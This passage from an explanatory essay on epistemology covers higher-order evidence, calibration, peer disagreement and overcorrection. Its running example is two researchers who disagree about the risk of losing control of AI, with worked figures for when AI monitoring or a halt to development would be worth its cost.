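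Others have tried to defend more of the theory. Ye (2023) proposes a new version, Evidence-Discounting Calibrationism, and argues that it is plausible in its own right and avoids the traditional version's difficulties. Bradley (2025), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, argues that "ought" changes its meaning with the context, much as "tall" does when people switch from discussing the general public to basketball players. On this view, the judgment version is right when someone has to proceed from their present beliefs, and the evidence version is right when they have time to reconsider them. So Ruth should correct her 90% and give the result if she has to advise someone this afternoon, but go back over the argument if she has a free month.

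### What to set aside

Independence is also harder to state than it looks. In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen describes Alicia, who works out a fact about some people's birthdays from two other facts and is 99% sure of it. She then learns that someone had slipped her a drug that makes people draw the wrong conclusion from such problems 30% of the time while feeling clear-headed. Christensen thinks her confidence should drop to about 70%. He thinks she should set aside what the two facts directly show about the conclusion and ask how likely it is to be true, given that someone in her condition reached it so confidently.

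Ruth can still use facts about her evidence and reasoning, as long as she doesn't rely on the reasoning being correct. Suppose you and a friend disagree about how to split a restaurant bill, and you know your friend is bad at sums with sevens in them. If the bill has three sevens, you should take that into account. Ruth may likewise consider that her argument has many steps or depends on one report, since such arguments often fail.

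Another difficulty is that setting aside the disputed reasoning may leave a person with very little to go on. A conspiracy theorist who rejects most of what you believe could then force you to doubt your beliefs, because you would have no undisputed way to show that you were the more reliable of the two. Christensen suggests that people may be entitled by default to trust their own thinking, though good evidence of unreliability can weaken that entitlement. This may be the best defense of Ruth's decision to stay at 90% if her record doesn't apply. But it is a weak defense for someone with a record of overconfidence, unless she can explain why her overconfidence would be limited to other questions.

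Self-doubt about a belief can also spread to the judgments used to correct it. Christensen describes Isaac, who loathes his country's president and is convinced that the man is a habitual liar. Isaac knows that his loathing may distort this belief. It may also distort his estimate of how large that distortion is, and his opinion of the people who disagree. Christensen does not know whether or where such doubts stop. Ruth has the same problem when she judges whether her log applies to AI control, because she can guess which answer would let her keep her view. She could describe the log to someone outside both camps, without telling them what she believes, and ask them to estimate the chance that it applies.

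### The case for standing firm

Some philosophers reject the correction altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes Anton and Ana, who draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Only Anton has reasoned correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right only 60% of the time. Under simple calibrationism, each should be 60% confident in their own answer, so Anton's better reasoning makes no difference. On the opposing view, Anton should believe what his evidence supports, because news about his condition doesn't change what the evidence supports.

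The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Higher-Order Evidence* reports two further arguments on this side. The first is that someone who has reasoned perfectly can expect doubts about their reliability to lead them away from the truth. The second is that calibrationism seems to undermine itself, since capable philosophers reject it and its supporters should therefore become less confident in it. Elga replies that such a principle must be exempt from its own demands, and Christensen that people should keep following it even when they have reason to doubt it.

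The problem with standing firm is that Anton and Ana can't tell which of them reasoned correctly. Each will think the advice "keep your belief if you reasoned correctly" applies to them, and so will Ruth and Martin. A compromise is to keep the belief while admitting that the evidence probably doesn't support it. But someone who did this repeatedly could mark each of their own answers as correct, build up a perfect record, and conclude that they had been reliable. Ruth and Martin avoid this problem by settling each other's claims.

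It is sensible to keep your confidence when the evidence that you are unreliable is poor. If a known practical joker smirks and says he has drugged your coffee, you needn't reconsider everything you believe. Martin's remark that people in safety groups are alarmists is closer to the joker's warning than to the one from ground control. Ruth has much better reason to respond to a scored record than to his remark.

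### Disagreeing with an equal

Disagreement, like hypoxia, can be evidence that your judgment is unreliable. In Christensen's best-known example, which Bradley discusses, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One is confident that each person owes $43, and the other that each owes $45. If they have the same information and are equally good at arithmetic, each should give the two answers about equal probability. Elga's equal weight view generalizes this. On this view, your confidence that you are right should be what it would have been if, before thinking about the question, you had learned that you and the other person would disagree in these circumstances.

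If Ruth and Martin regard each other as equals in this sense, and start from their corrected figures of 75% and 10%, each should move to about 42.5%. If both agreed that Ruth was twice as likely as Martin to be the better judge, their shared figure would be about 53%.

It is harder to identify an equal here than at a restaurant. Ruth has to judge Martin's reliability without using her views on the disputed question, but they also disagree about training methods, companies and governments. Elga argues that when people differ over most of morality or religion, too little common ground may remain for either to judge the other. Ruth and Martin have a little more common ground because they have both forecast some of the same events. Their scores on those forecasts are evidence that doesn't depend on who is right about 2040, although it is again uncertain whether short-term accuracy carries over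 to longer-term questions.

Ruth should also count the disagreement only once. Martin's coworkers share many of his sources, so she shouldn't move further toward their view each time she meets one of them.

### When to stop second-guessing

After moving to 75%, Ruth should not move again just because her 75% claims came true only 65% of the time. That figure describes claims she first judged to be 75% likely, and she first judged this one to be 90% likely. Moving again would repeat the parent's mistake with the dance competition. Instead, she can record both her first and her corrected figure for each new forecast. If the corrected figures turn out too high or too low, she will have a reason to adjust her method.

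Doubt without any new evidence has no natural stopping point. Suppose Ruth decides there is an even chance that her 90% is unreliable, and that she would fall back on 50% if it is. She moves to 70%, the average of the two. If she then doubts the 70% in the same way, she moves to 60%, then to 55%, and she keeps approaching 50% for as long as she keeps doubting, without learning anything about AI.

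Roush's rule settles a doubt by giving the person a definite number to move to, but they must trust their reasoning enough to apply it. The *Higher-Order Evidence* entry also reports Joshua Schechter's suggestion that people with limited abilities may stop once they have done what they can. In practice, Ruth could correct her number once for her record and once for the disagreement, then leave it alone until she has more outcomes, a new argument or a better estimate of whether her record applies.

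### Correcting too far

A person who discovers they are overconfident may overcorrect. Suppose claims like Ruth's come true 75% of the time. Her expected Brier score is 0.21 if she says 90%, about 0.19 if she says 75% and 0.25 if she says 50%, so dropping to 50% is worse than not correcting at all. The expected score worsens with the square of the distance from the true rate, so any figure below 60% would be worse than her original 90%. Martin has less room for error. If his 99% claims come true 90% of the time, he would do worse by dropping below 81% than by staying at 99%.

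Roush mentions that a person's upbringing may also leave them less confident than their reliability warrants, in which case, under the rule, they should become more confident. If the claims that a junior researcher holds at 70% come true 85% of the time, she should say 85%. If she modestly said 70%, she would deprive her colleagues of information, especially if someone less accurate but more assertive were part of the discussion.

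Hedging can also produce good calibration without much knowledge. Roush's example is a forecaster who gives the same chance of rain every day, equal to the share of days in the year when it rains. Nobody could use that forecast to decide when to carry an umbrella. A researcher who answers every question about AI with "it could go either way" has the same problem, or a worse one if the answers don't match the base rate. Ruth can use discrimination to check a correction. If the correction makes her forecasts for likely and unlikely events almost the same, she is losing knowledge along with her overconfidence.

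### Acting on a less confident belief

A change in confidence doesn't always call for a change in action. In Roush's version of the case, the pilot wonders whether she has enough fuel to fly fifty miles farther than planned. Roush notes that 74.5% confidence might be low enough to justify keeping to the original plan if the pilot has no particular reason to divert, though that depends on the stakes. In Schoenfield's version, a pilot who is 60% confident turns back because she won't accept a 40% chance of death for a weekend in Hawaii.

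The same is true of decisions about AI. Suppose that losing control would do 100 units of damage. A monitoring program costs 1 unit and would prevent a fifth of such losses, so it is worthwhile if the risk is above 5%. A long halt to AI development costs 80 units and would prevent all of them, so it is worthwhile only if the risk is above 80%.

| | Risk | Pay for monitoring? | Halt development? |
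|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth before correction | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Ruth after correction | 75% | Yes | No |
| Martin before correction | 1% | No | No |
| Martin after correction | 10% | Yes | No |

Correcting someone's confidence changes their decision only if it moves their estimate of the risk across the threshold for acting, so it helps to work out that threshold before arguing about the probability. Lowering confidence may not affect support for cheap precautions, because even a 10% risk of catastrophe can justify them. In this example, Ruth supports monitoring at either figure. But expensive measures may be worth their cost only if catastrophe is very likely, so a lower estimate could change whether someone supports them. Correcting overconfidence can also raise an estimate, as it does for Martin.

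A small risk justifies a project only if the project reduces that risk, and does so better than other uses of the same time and money. If the monitoring program prevented only one loss in a hundred, it wouldn't be worth paying for, because the risk would have to be above 100% to justify the cost.

A researcher can reasonably spend years on an approach that she expects to fail. Suppose 200 people are working on a method with a 50% chance of success, and two are working on an unusual one with a 10% chance. If the value a new person adds is proportional to the method's chance of success divided by the number of people already working on it, she would contribute 20 times as much by joining the smaller team. The real difference may be quite different, since some methods need a large team before they produce anything. If she joins the smaller team, she should tell her colleagues that she gives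 the method a 10% chance, because they may otherwise assume from her choice that she is sure it will work.
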